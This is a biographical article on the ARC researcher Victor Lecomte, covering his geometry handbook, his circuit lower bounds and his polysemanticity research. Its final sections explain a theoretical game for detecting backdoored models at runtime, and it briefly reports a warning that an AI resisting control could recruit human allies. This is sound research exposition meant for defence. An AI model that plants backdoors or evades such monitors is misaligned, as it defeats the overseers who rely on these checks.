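# Victor Lecomte: from theoretical computer science to the Alignment Research Center

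## Education, career and colleagues

Victor Lecomte is a theoretical computer scientist who works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He studied in Belgium and New York and finished a PhD at Stanford University in 2025. His earlier papers are about how much time or circuitry a computation needs. His later papers are mostly about neural networks and what mathematics can establish about their behaviour.

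Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about computation. Computational complexity, a branch of the field, studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires. Many of its results are lower bounds, which are proofs that no method can solve a problem with fewer resources than a stated amount. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. During training, a computer adjusts the neurons' numerical weights until the outputs improve. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. As *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account from December 2025, points out, a programmer can take an ordinary program apart into subroutines, whereas people can watch a neural network get better at a task without knowing how it does it.

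That ignorance matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its current work as theoretical research on "formal mechanistic explanations" of neural networks, meaning accounts that derive a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Its researchers abandon an algorithm as soon as they can describe a plausible way it would eventually fail, so they can reject most ideas on paper without building anything. ARC acknowledges that this approach may miss strategies that exploit some structure in realistic networks. Complexity theorists would recognise the approach, since they also look for the worst case.

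### From Louvain to Stanford

Lecomte's homepage lists undergraduate study at UCLouvain in Belgium, a master's in Columbia University's theory group, and a PhD in Stanford's theory group, where Li-Yang Tan advised him. *Geometry in competitive programming* (Lecomte, 2018) was his thesis for a master's degree in computer science and engineering, also at UCLouvain, so Columbia was his second period of master's study. Yves Deville supervised the thesis and François Aubry co-supervised it.

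Lecomte had most likely reached Columbia by the end of 2018, though he gives no dates for his time in New York. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, he discusses under the username vlecomte how he tackled a problem from the 2018 Greater New York regional, a contest for university teams. Another contestant jokes about being glad to have him out of the region the next year.

He also mentors in MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research under established researchers. His MATS mentor page, *Victor Lecomte*, describes him as an ARC researcher who worked on computational complexity at Stanford "before pivoting to AI safety research". The page gives no year for the mentoring.

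### The geometry handbook

Lecomte was involved in several ways in competitive programming, where contestants write programs against the clock and a judging system tests whether they give correct answers within time and memory limits. When he had to choose a thesis topic, he posted on Codeforces as vlecomte, saying that the subjects on offer did not excite him much and asking for ideas. He mentioned that he trained future contestants for the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for secondary school students. His own first suggestion was geometry, which became his topic.

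Many contestants dislike geometry problems because rounding errors can make a program fail even when its method is right. Lecomte attributed this mostly to a lack of training and wrote a free handbook to provide it. The version in the thesis has chapters on precision, plane geometry and three-dimensional geometry. It assumes only high school mathematics and includes short code for every operation, since some contests require people to type everything from scratch.

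The most original part is probably the chapter on precision. Computers store most real numbers approximately. In the usual format, each basic operation on exact inputs introduces a relative error below 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, a constant that Lecomte writes as ε. Subtraction can make the relative error much larger. For example, 1000 ± 0.001 and 999 ± 0.001 are both accurate to about one part in a million, but their difference is 1 ± 0.002. The absolute error has doubled, while the relative error is about two thousand times larger. Nearly every geometric formula involves subtraction, so Lecomte advises programmers to track absolute error instead.

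His model needs one number, M, an upper limit on every value in the program. Each addition or subtraction then adds a rounding error of at most Mε. If one quantity took *a* operations to compute and another took *b*, the error in their sum is at most (a + b + 1)Mε, which includes both old errors and the new one. By induction, a value that takes n operations is off by at most nMε.

Multiplication breaks this rule, so Lecomte fixes it by tracking the dimension of each quantity. If lengths are at most M, areas stay below about M² and volumes below about M³, with errors near nM²ε and nM³ε. With coordinates up to 10,000, an area that takes ten operations is off by roughly a ten-millionth. The model must exclude division, because dividing by an imprecise number close to zero can produce almost anything. Square roots of imprecise numbers also lose accuracy, since an error of δ under the root can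 become an error of √δ.

One of his examples is a contest problem about two dogs that run at equal speed along zigzag paths of up to 100,000 segments. The program must find how close the dogs come to each other. The obvious solution keeps a running total of the distance, which can reach about 1.4 billion. Each of the 100,000 additions can introduce a rounding error proportional to the total, so the result could be wrong by 0.016, while the judges tolerate only 0.0001. Lecomte reports that the actual error gets fairly close to 0.016 and that the judging system rejects the program.

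The model provides a guarantee from the formula alone, without test runs. ARC wants something similar for neural networks, on a vastly larger scale. The resemblance is loose, and it would be a stretch to see a research plan in a student's handbook.

The second half of the thesis was a contest that Lecomte held on Codeforces on 6 May 2018, with problems he wrote himself. It was three hours long according to vlecomte's announcement, but four according to the thesis. Lecomte wanted to show that geometry problems could be more varied, especially in three dimensions.

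In the first of the four problems, a sledder on a mountain made of triangles can never go uphill, and the program must compute the area the sledder can reach. The solution treats each triangle as a node in a graph, links neighbouring triangles, and uses a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the greatest height at which the sledder can enter each one. In the second problem, two people spin pens with lasers on both ends, and the task is to find when the beams will cross. Two lines in space that are not parallel meet exactly when they lie in one plane. Writing out that condition gives a quadratic equation and avoids the special cases that arise in the more obvious approach. The remaining two problems are to find the area of a country on a polar map and the best way to spread a limited supply of gold paint over a set of cubes.

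The contest was too hard for most people. More than 30 registered, but only 8 submitted any code. Two solved the first two problems, and nobody solved the others. Lecomte said he was slightly disappointed but considered the contest a success, citing a survey in which more than 70% of respondents liked or loved each problem. Only eight people answered the survey, and they presumably did not include those who had given up.

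The handbook did much better. The Codeforces post announcing its larger version has a score of 450 votes, and one reader marked typos on 13 pages, and Lecomte fixed them. The most substantial objection was to his advice on error. Contest judges usually accept an answer if either its relative or its absolute error is small enough. Lecomte called that rule misleading because a large input can have a tiny answer that still has a large absolute error, so a correct program may fail.

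A commenter replied that a purely absolute tolerance loose enough for the largest inputs would accept nonsense on small ones, such as 0.0 when the right answer is 3.0. That seems right, and Lecomte partly accommodated it by suggesting a tolerance that grows with the size of the *input*, an idea that also appears in a footnote of the thesis. The commenter at first mistook this for the existing rule. After Lecomte explained the difference, the commenter admitted the misreading but still thought such cases too rare to justify a more complicated standard. Lecomte had the stronger mathematical argument, but whether contests should adopt his suggestion is a matter of taste.

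When someone asked why the book had no chapter on convex hulls, a standard topic, he answered that he hadn't written it yet. He couldn't promise a date, and he planned to release the source under a free licence so that someone else could take over if he ran out of time.

### The turn to alignment

Nothing in the thesis concerns AI. The first sign of Lecomte's interest in the subject is a one-line biography on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In it Lecomte, then a PhD student, says he is interested in AI alignment and visited ARC in summer 2022. He doesn't say what he did there or for how long. His only comment on the forum summarizes norms for honest discussion (give concrete probabilities, keep the alternative hypothesis in mind) and doesn't discuss AI.

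On his homepage, he dates the change a year later, writing that he has been "reorienting towards slightly more useful things" since 2023. He mentions learning theory and algorithms as part of that, but doesn't say there that the useful thing is alignment, or why complexity theory was less useful.

His publications fit the date. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper on neurons that respond to several unrelated features of their input, and in September 2024 he co-wrote one on backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a secret input. So he turned to alignment in the middle of his PhD, although the MATS biography could suggest that he finished one career before starting another.

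The backdoor paper lists Lecomte as an ARC researcher, so he had joined by September 2024, before he had his doctorate. His homepage, his MATS biography and ARC's staff page don't give a starting date or his reasons for joining. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, as of December 2025 ARC usually took people on as visiting researchers for ten weeks, then hired those for whom the arrangement worked. His summer visit may have been an early version of that, but this is a guess.

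### ARC and the people there

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. He had just left OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team, and at first he was ARC's only researcher. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. ARC's team for testing AI models for dangerous abilities has since become a separate organisation, METR.

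By April 2024 Christiano had left ARC for the US government's AI Safety Institute. He lists himself as a former technical lead of the institute and of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body he still advises. He came back to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In the announcement, *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) said he would spend the next six months mainly on ARC's own research, while working one day a week for the government.

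Soon after, in September, Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported his warning there that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people off against each other. There is no indication on Lecomte's homepage or in his biographies of whether he shares Christiano's views.

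Jacob Hilton is ARC's vice president of research. He earned a PhD in set theory from the University of Leeds and then worked at OpenAI on human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability. An older MATS mentor page, *Jacob Hilton*, still lists him as executive director, the post that Christiano now holds.

Mark Xu has been involved with ARC almost from the beginning. He and Christiano signed a hiring notice in December 2021. By May 2026, ARC listed Xu as an external collaborator. Christiano, Hilton and Xu are Lecomte's co-authors on the backdoor paper.

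Eric Neyman is a colleague of Lecomte's but, judging by the publication lists, not a co-author. Neyman first came to ARC as an intern in 2022, the year Lecomte visited. Like Lecomte, he had been in theoretical computer science at Columbia, where he wrote a PhD under Tim Roughgarden on reasoning under uncertainty. The papers Neyman lists on his website, *Eric Neyman*, include one with Christiano and Xu but none with Lecomte. RankDBLP's *Victor Lecomte* also doesn't list him as a co-author on the papers from 2023 to 2025.

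It is unclear whether Neyman is still on the staff. His website describes him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but ARC's staff page now lists only five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Neither page is dated, but the staff list must come from the more recent of Christiano's two spells at ARC, because it lists him as executive director alongside Winer, who was still a physics postdoc in Princeton with an ARC affiliation at the end of 2025. In June 2026, Winer (2026) set out the group's current plans in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, noting that he was not speaking for the whole organisation.

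The working day seems much like that of a university theory group. The December 2025 visitor found that researchers had their own projects, met regularly in case someone was stuck, and argued a lot about combinatorics problems at the whiteboard.

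## Research in theoretical computer science

Before he turned to neural networks, Lecomte worked mainly on computational complexity, especially lower bounds for circuits. Three of his papers are representative of that period. He wrote the earliest at Columbia, on a fellowship from the Belgian American Educational Foundation, and the other two at Stanford with his adviser, Li-Yang Tan.

Results in this field usually ignore constant factors. O(n) means at most some constant times n, and Ω(n) means at least some constant times n. Logarithms are to base 2. The logarithm of the logarithm, log log n, appears often and grows very slowly. It is 4 when n is 65,536 and only 6 when n is 2⁶⁴.

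### Wilber's bounds for search trees

A binary search tree stores keys, such as numbers, so that at each node, smaller keys are in the left branch and larger keys are in the right. A search starts at the top and goes left or right at each node. In a balanced tree with n keys, this takes about log n steps. If the searches follow a pattern, rearranging the tree as they proceed can reduce the number of steps, though the steps spent rearranging also count.

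In 1985 Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan introduced the splay tree, a search tree that moves each key to the top after a search for it. They conjectured that its running time is always within a constant factor of that of the best possible search tree, even one arranged with advance knowledge of all the searches. Iacono surveyed work on this dynamic optimality conjecture in *In pursuit of the dynamic optimality conjecture* (2013). The conjecture is plausible only because the comparison is limited to search trees, since an unrestricted program given the searches in advance could simply store the answers.

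Proving that a tree is close to optimal requires a lower bound on the optimum for each sequence of searches. Wilber proposed two such bounds in 1986. Both are valid up to constant factors and an extra term proportional to the number of searches.

The Alternation bound uses a separate reference tree that never changes and has its keys at the bottom. At each node, one counts the runs of consecutive searches that go the same way, then adds up the counts. For example, if the top node separates 1–3 from 4–5, the searches 4, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2 go right, left, left, right, right, left there, which makes four runs. If the tree then splits 1 from 2–3, the remaining three nodes contribute 2, 2 and 3, for a total of 11. Splitting 1–2 from 3 instead gives 12. Every reference tree gives a valid bound, so one can take the largest.

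The Funnel bound needs no reference tree. Each search is a point, with its key on the horizontal axis and its time on the vertical axis. The funnel of a point p is the set of earlier points that form an otherwise empty rectangle with p at the opposite corner. In order of time, these points form runs that lie to the left or right of p, and the bound is the total number of runs over all searches. For the searches 3, 1, 4, 2, the funnel of the last search contains all three earlier ones, which lie right, left and right of it, so it contributes 3. The earlier searches contribute 0, 1 and 1, so the Funnel bound is 5.

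Wilber conjectured that the Funnel bound is always at least as large as the Alternation bound, up to a constant factor, and that it matches the optimum. Both conjectures were still open more than thirty years later.

Lecomte and Weinstein (2019), in *Settling the relationship between Wilber's bounds for dynamic optimality*, proved that the Funnel bound dominates the Alternation bound. For m searches, the Alternation bound is at most O(Funnel + m) for any reference tree. They also constructed sequences on which the Funnel bound is larger by a factor of log log n for all reference trees at once. Earlier work had found such sequences only for a reference tree fixed beforehand, so a different tree might still have given a larger Alternation bound. The factor can't be any larger, because the number of operations a data structure called the Tango tree performs is always within a factor of O(log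 log n) of the Alternation bound.

To prove that the Funnel bound dominates the Alternation bound, Lecomte and Weinstein start with two groups of searches, one on low keys and one on high keys. Shuffling them together raises the Alternation bound at the node that separates the groups. Each switch between groups also adds a run to some point's funnel, either in the original sequence or in its reverse. Repeating the argument down the reference tree shows that the Alternation bound is at most the sum of the forward and backward Funnel bounds.

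Reversing a sequence can change its Funnel bound. The sequence 1, 3, 2 has a bound of 3, but its reverse, 2, 3, 1, has a bound of 2. Erik Demaine and colleagues wrote in 2009 that it seemed "daunting" to prove that flips and rotations of the plot change the bound by only a constant factor. Lecomte and Weinstein proved this by counting a pattern they call a z-rectangle, which consists of four searches whose keys are in the relative order 3, 1, 4, 2, with no other point in the rectangle they span. The Funnel bound is twice the number of z-rectangles, give or take O(m). Rotating the plot by 90 degrees turns z-rectangles into z-rectangles, so their number stays the same. Reversing time amounts to a half turn and a left-right flip, and the flip doesn't change the bound because it only swaps the labels "left" and "right".

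To show the gap of log log n, they searched for keys at doubling distances in a scrambled order, such as i + 1, i + 4, i + 2, i + 8. The sequence repeats this block many times before moving on to the next i. With 16 keys, that makes 576 searches. Because of the scrambled order, every search tree needs many steps. But wherever a reference tree splits the keys, nearly all the keys of a typical block fall on the same side, so the Alternation bound misses most of these steps.

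This ruled out improving the guarantee for Tango trees by choosing a different reference tree, even a random one. Chalermsook, Chuzhoy and Saranurak (2019), in *Pinning Down the Strong Wilber 1 Bound for Binary Search Trees*, independently found a slightly smaller gap, log log n divided by log log log n, but theirs also holds for several stronger variants of the Alternation bound. *The Geometry of Tree-Based Sorting* (2021) credits Lecomte and Weinstein with settling a 30-year-old question.

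They made much less progress on Wilber's other conjecture, that the Funnel bound matches the optimum. They proved that when a sequence has only a constant number of z-rectangles, one of the two parts of a stronger lower bound is also small. *Hardness Amplification for Dynamic Binary Search Trees* (2024), which Lecomte wrote with Shunhua Jiang, Weinstein and Sorrachai Yingchareonthawornchai, treats the rotation result as further evidence for the conjecture, since rotation doesn't affect the optimum either. That paper studies how combining several sequences into a larger one affects Wilber's bounds.

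Research on dynamic optimality has progressed a lot in 2026. When Lecomte and Weinstein wrote, nobody could prove that the splay tree or its main rival, an algorithm called Greedy, always stays within a smaller factor of the optimum than the log n that any balanced tree achieves. *Splay trees are almost dynamically optimal* (2026) is about the splay tree, the original candidate, and *The Greedy Binary Search Tree is Non-trivially Competitive* (2026) gives the first non-trivial guarantee for Greedy. In September, *A Refined Analysis of the Sequential Access Theorem for Splay Trees* (2026) still described the conjecture for splay trees as a central open question. The title of an October paper, *Dynamically optimal weight-balanced binary search trees* (2026), suggests an answer for a different kind of tree.

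### Short polynomials for DNF formulas

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". Each AND is a term, and the size s of the formula is its number of terms. Lecomte and Tan studied how short a polynomial can be while still approximating such a formula.

To turn logic into polynomials, write −1 for a true input and 1 for a false one, and let the output be 1 for true and 0 for false. The AND of two variables then has the Fourier expansion

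AND(x₁, x₂) = ¼ − ¼x₁ − ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂.

If both inputs are true, all four parts equal ¼ and the sum is 1. If x₁ is true and x₂ is false, the sum is ¼ + ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0, and the other two cases also give 0.

Every Boolean function has exactly one expansion of this kind. The coefficient for a set of variables is the average, over all inputs, of the function's value times the product of those variables. A function of n variables can have 2ⁿ coefficients, but a few of them often dominate. A function is ε-concentrated on M coefficients if the squares of all the others add up to at most ε. If polynomials with few terms approximate every function in a class, an algorithm that can query inputs of its choice can learn the class quickly, even when no function in the class fits the data perfectly.

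In 1992 Yishay Mansour proved that, for any fixed ε, every DNF of size s is concentrated on s^O(log log s) Fourier coefficients. He conjectured that the exponent could be a constant. In *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs* (2021), Lecomte and Tan improved the bound to s^O(log log k) for formulas in which each variable appears in at most k terms. Since k is at most s, this is at least as good as Mansour's bound for every DNF.

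Earlier bounds grew much faster with k. Adam Klivans, Homin Lee and Andrew Wan had an exponent of O(16ᵏ), which Rocco Servedio and Tan reduced to O(k^1.5) in 2019. For k = 16, ignoring constants, those exponents are about 18 quintillion and 64, compared with 2 in Lecomte and Tan's bound. Lecomte and Tan also proved Mansour's conjecture outright for k below roughly log log s. Nobody had previously proved it for any k that grows with s.

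Their main idea is to relate each coefficient to the terms of the formula. The terms that a random input makes true cover S if every variable in S appears in at least one of them. The coefficient for S can be large only if this is reasonably likely. In "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", covering x₁ alone requires only the first term to be true, which has probability 1/4, and the coefficient is −3/16. Covering both x₁ and x₃ requires both terms to be true, which has probability 1/16, and the coefficient is −1/16.

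Suppose that covering S takes terms with u variables in total. The terms in any given cover are all true with probability 2⁻ᵘ. If each variable appears in at most k terms, there are at most about (k + 1)^|S| covers, where |S| is the number of variables in S. When u is large enough, the factor 2⁻ᵘ more than offsets the number of covers, and one can discard the coefficients.

Very long terms are almost never true, so one can also drop them and assume that each term has at most w variables, where w is about log s. Lecomte and Tan then set the cutoff u at about w log k, which leaves (log k)^O(w) coefficients, or s^O(log log k). To bound what remains, they modified a compression-based proof by Alexander Razborov. Razborov recorded each variable's position within its own term, but they recorded all the positions together within the union of the terms, which takes less space when the union is small.

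Improving log log k to log log log k would strengthen Mansour's bound for all DNFs, but they didn't see how to do it. They singled out one difficult case, a DNF with n random terms of log n variables each, all drawn from the same log² n variables. They knew researchers who had spent a lot of time trying to prove Mansour's conjecture for this formula or use it as a counterexample.

*Fourier entropy of threshold functions and their compositions* (October 2026) obtains a bound of (2s)^(2(41 + 7 log k)/ε) coefficients by a different method and cites Lecomte and Tan for sharper dependence on k. The newer bound has explicit constants, but the log k in its exponent is much worse than the log log k in Lecomte and Tan's bound once k is large.

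### Majority from functions that read few inputs

The majority function outputs 1 if at least half of its n inputs are 1. Suppose it is computed in two stages. Inner functions each read only k inputs and output a single bit, and an outer function of any complexity combines those bits. How many inner functions does this take?

At least n/k inner functions are needed, since each reads at most k of the n inputs and every input must be read. That is enough for parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. Each inner function computes the parity of its own group, and the outer function computes the parity of the results. For majority, the obvious method is to count the 1s in each group, which takes more than one bit. With 150 inputs in groups of 15, each count ranges from 0 to 15 and needs four bits, so the ten groups need 40 inner functions, one for each bit, compared with 10 for parity.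 In general, this method uses about (n/k) log k inner functions.

In *The composition complexity of majority* (2022), Lecomte, Ramakrishnan and Tan proved that this is optimal up to a constant factor, provided that k is at most n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0. It was easy to show that n/k functions are too few, but even a lower bound of 1.1n/k seemed hard to prove. Pavel Hrubeš and Anup Rao had proved a stronger bound in 2015, but only for a function they designed for the purpose.

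The proof's central idea is counterintuitive, in that the outputs of the inner functions reveal more about an input when fewer of those functions read it. Lecomte and colleagues first considered a function that outputs the exact number of 1s in its input. Suppose only one inner function, g₁, reads the input xᵢ. The outputs of the other inner functions leave at most two possible totals. Flipping xᵢ changes the total by one without affecting those outputs, so the two possibilities must be consecutive, such as 70 and 71. All the outputs together determine the total, and therefore also xᵢ, which is 1 if the total is 71 and 0 if it is 70.

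If q inner functions read xᵢ, there are up to 2^q possible totals, and the outputs reveal less about xᵢ, but still at least 2^−O(q) bits. Since m one-bit outputs can reveal at most m bits about the n inputs, m ≥ n · 2^−O(q). On average, q = mk/n functions read each input. Substituting m = qn/k gives q · 2^O(q) ≥ k, so q must be at least proportional to log k, and m at least proportional to (n/k) log k.

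Majority outputs only one bit, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. Lecomte and colleagues therefore set some inputs aside as controls. Switching the controls one at a time from 0 to 1 shifts the threshold, and the point at which the output changes reveals the exact number of 1s among the ordinary inputs, as long as that number is close to half. Another group of inputs acts as a buffer, so that no inner function depends on both a control and an ordinary input. Without the buffer, every new setting of the controls could require a new set of inner functions.

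The theorem also gives a new proof that bounded-width branching programs, which read one input at a time with constant memory, need length Ω(n log n) to compute majority. Other researchers had proved this bound by 1990 using completely different methods, and it was still the best known in 2022.

The larger target was depth-3 circuits, which have three layers of AND and OR gates. For decades, the best lower bounds on their size for any explicit function have been 2^Ω(√n), and researchers have improved only the constant in the exponent. The best known depth-3 circuits for the majority function are somewhat larger, at 2^O(√(n log n)). A 2006 construction appeared to reduce this to 2^O(√n), but it contained a mistake.

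Existing techniques mostly rely on sensitivity, the number of single-input flips that change a function's output. Parity is maximally sensitive, so these techniques can't show that majority is harder than parity, but counting inner functions can. This count also connects directly to circuits, because m inner functions that each read k inputs give a depth-3 circuit of size at most about 2ᵐ + m · 2ᵏ. If O(√n) functions of O(√n) inputs could compute majority, then majority would have depth-3 circuits of size 2^O(√n).

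The theorem rules out only that design, not depth-3 circuits of other shapes, so by itself it doesn't improve any circuit lower bound. Lecomte and colleagues planned to make the inner and outer functions more powerful step by step, beginning with decision trees that read O(√n) inputs, where which input is read next can depend on the values already read. They stated two such steps as conjectures and noted that it wouldn't take many more to reach the full power of depth-3 circuits.

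The approach may go further. Razborov and Steven Rudich had shown that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, arguments that apply to too many functions can't prove strong circuit lower bounds. The proof here relies on special properties of counting, so it seems to avoid that obstacle.

Mansour's conjecture and the depth-3 problem were open when Lecomte's papers appeared, but either may have been resolved since. By October 2026, OpenAI had released solutions to many open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) discusses one of them, a proof that at least six colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. He had expected a clever computer search, but the proof took an entirely different approach.

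### Other papers

Lecomte's other work outside AI covers more varied topics. *Forward-checking filtering for nested cardinality constraints* (2016), with Pierre Schaus, takes a method for ruling out choices early and applies it to production planning at a tissue manufacturer, where the schedule has to account for energy costs. In 2020 he co-wrote a cryptography report with Allison Bishop and others. *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries on the path* (2022), with Gergely Ódor and Patrick Thiran, studies how to find where something that spreads along a line, such as an infection, began. The algorithm can look up when the spread reached particular points, and the paper compares choosing all the points in advance with choosing each one after seeing the earlier results.

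## First papers on AI safety: neurons with several meanings, and backdoors

Lecomte's first papers on AI safety use small, artificial settings where it is possible to count things or prove theorems. The earlier paper is about why individual neurons are hard to interpret, and the later one is about detecting a model that misbehaves only on rare inputs.

### Neurons that share features by chance

Many neurons in a neural network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features of the input, such as dogs and airplanes. This makes mechanistic interpretability, explaining a network from its internal workings, harder than it would be if each neuron responded to one recognisable feature.

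The usual explanation is that a network has more features to represent than neurons, so some features have to share a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this with small networks trained on artificial features. As the features became rarer, neurons went from representing one feature to representing several.

*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) proposed a second explanation, which can be true alongside the first. A network starts with random weights, so some neuron will happen to be slightly more correlated with dogs than the others, and training strengthens that correlation. If the same neuron also happens to be the one most correlated with airplanes, it may end up representing both, even when other neurons are free.

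They demonstrated this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It has n features and at least as many hidden neurons, m, so every feature could have its own neuron. Each feature i has a vector of m weights, Wᵢ, that connects it to the hidden neurons, and the network uses the same weights to compute its output from those neurons. When only feature i is on, the output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is therefore perfect if every vector has length 1 and no two vectors have a positive dot product.

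Giving each feature its own neuron meets these conditions. Two features can also share a neuron if their weights are +1 and −1. Their product is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so sharing causes no error.

Training also includes an L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. The penalty pushes all nonzero weights towards zero with equal strength, while training to reproduce the input pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Suppose at some point the downward push is 0.001 and the upward push is 2% of the weight. A weight of 0.1 gains 0.002 and loses 0.001, so it grows. A weight of 0.02 gains only 0.0004, so it shrinks. The cutoff between growing and shrinking rises as the small weights disappear, until only one weight is left. Lecomte and his co-authors call this a winner-take-all dynamic.

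A network with n features and m neurons should have about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting with its largest weights on the same neuron, so about n²/(2m) pairs collide. In half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs and the neuron can keep representing both features.

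A network with 256 features and 1,024 neurons has four times as many neurons as it needs, but its 32,640 pairs of features should still produce about 32 collisions and 16 polysemantic neurons. Kushal Thaman and Trevor Chow trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, for which the formula predicts from 64 polysemantic neurons down to 4. The results followed the predicted trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. The experiments matter because the derivation is incomplete. Lecomte and colleagues could analyse how each feature settles on one neuron when the others don't interfere, but they couldn't prove how often the largest initial weight stays largest when the others do interfere.

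Chance collisions persist until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, or about 65,000 neurons for 256 features, whereas one neuron per feature should be enough to solve the problem if the usual explanation is right. Changing the training may be more efficient than adding neurons. One suggestion was to duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train a bit longer, in the hope that each copy would take over one feature.

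*Incidental polysemanticity* lists who did what. Lecomte proposed the project, which took shape in discussions with Rylan Schaeffer. He led the theoretical work, with significant help from Thaman, and wrote most of the post.

The main objection in the comments was that each training example has exactly one feature switched on, so features that share a neuron never appear together. If they did, their opposite signs would partly cancel. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features appeared together often enough and training lasted long enough. A co-author agreed that the result depends on this assumption but thought it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. Both wanted to see the effect measured.

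The commenter also asked why the L1 penalty was necessary, given that sharing does no harm in this setup. The co-author answered that without it, one could rotate the whole hidden layer without changing anything, so individual neurons would have no special meaning. The commenter accepted that. The objection about the data is more serious, because the toy model shows that chance sharing can happen but not how common it is in a network whose inputs contain many features at once.

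Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues then presented *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. They proposed noise in the neurons' activity as another possible cause of polysemanticity and called for research on how much performance a network would lose by avoiding it. Also in 2024, Lecomte co-wrote a paper with Schaeffer and others on maximum manifold capacity representations, a method for training image models without labels.

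Later researchers have mostly accepted the mechanism but have not established how much it matters in large models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence that a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise treats features sharing a neuron by chance as a complement to the usual explanation.

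Other work examines using more neurons as a remedy. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons reduces interference between features and improves accuracy. That result fits both explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders, which are trained to separate the features mixed together in another network's activity. It proves that when the number of neurons is much larger than n³, where n is the number of features, each feature very probably starts with a neuron that matches it well and matches the others only weakly. For 256 features, n³ is almost 17 million. The setting is different from Lecomte's, but this result also relies on a very large number of neurons.

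*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes polysemanticity in sparse autoencoders to features frequently appearing together, which is almost the reverse of the commenter's prediction. Both claims may be right, since a sparse autoencoder has to describe its input with few active units and may need fewer if it merges features that often occur together. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that measuring polysemanticity is also a problem, because a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts when it is really responding to one word with several senses.

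### The backdoor game

The secret input that activates a backdoor is called the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can detect a backdoor. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so it is unclear how much of the work was Lecomte's. It appeared in 2025 at ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science.

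Shafi Goldwasser and others had shown in 2022 that an attacker can use cryptography to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by examining the model alone. Christiano and his co-authors therefore gave the defender an easier task. The defender examines the model and one input, and decides whether that input is the trigger. A monitoring system could do this while the model is in use.

The game is about functions that output 0 or 1, all from some known class:

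1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class, along with the probability distribution of the inputs.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which case it is.

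The attacker also knows the defender's strategy. If the attacker could choose the trigger too, defence would be hopeless, because the attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they differ, and call either function the original. The defender couldn't tell which one had the backdoor.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. For example, the class might consist of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function f that outputs 1 on the trigger, then create the backdoored function f* by moving the 1 to another random input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0. Drawing the trigger after the attacker chooses f but before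 the attacker chooses f* prevents this.

### Defence by voting

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The single-1 functions have VC dimension 1, because they can give any one point either label, but none of them labels two points 1.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

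max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The proof shows that for VC dimension d, the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that the attacker can hold any defender to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or ½, whichever is larger. Suppose d is 1,000. If the two functions differ on at most one input in a million, the best defence wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If they may differ on one in 999, the attacker can reduce the defender to guessing.

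The defence works by learning a replacement for the suspect function. The defender runs the function on random inputs, uses the results to predict what a function from this class should output on the given input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input as the trigger if most predictions disagree with the actual output.

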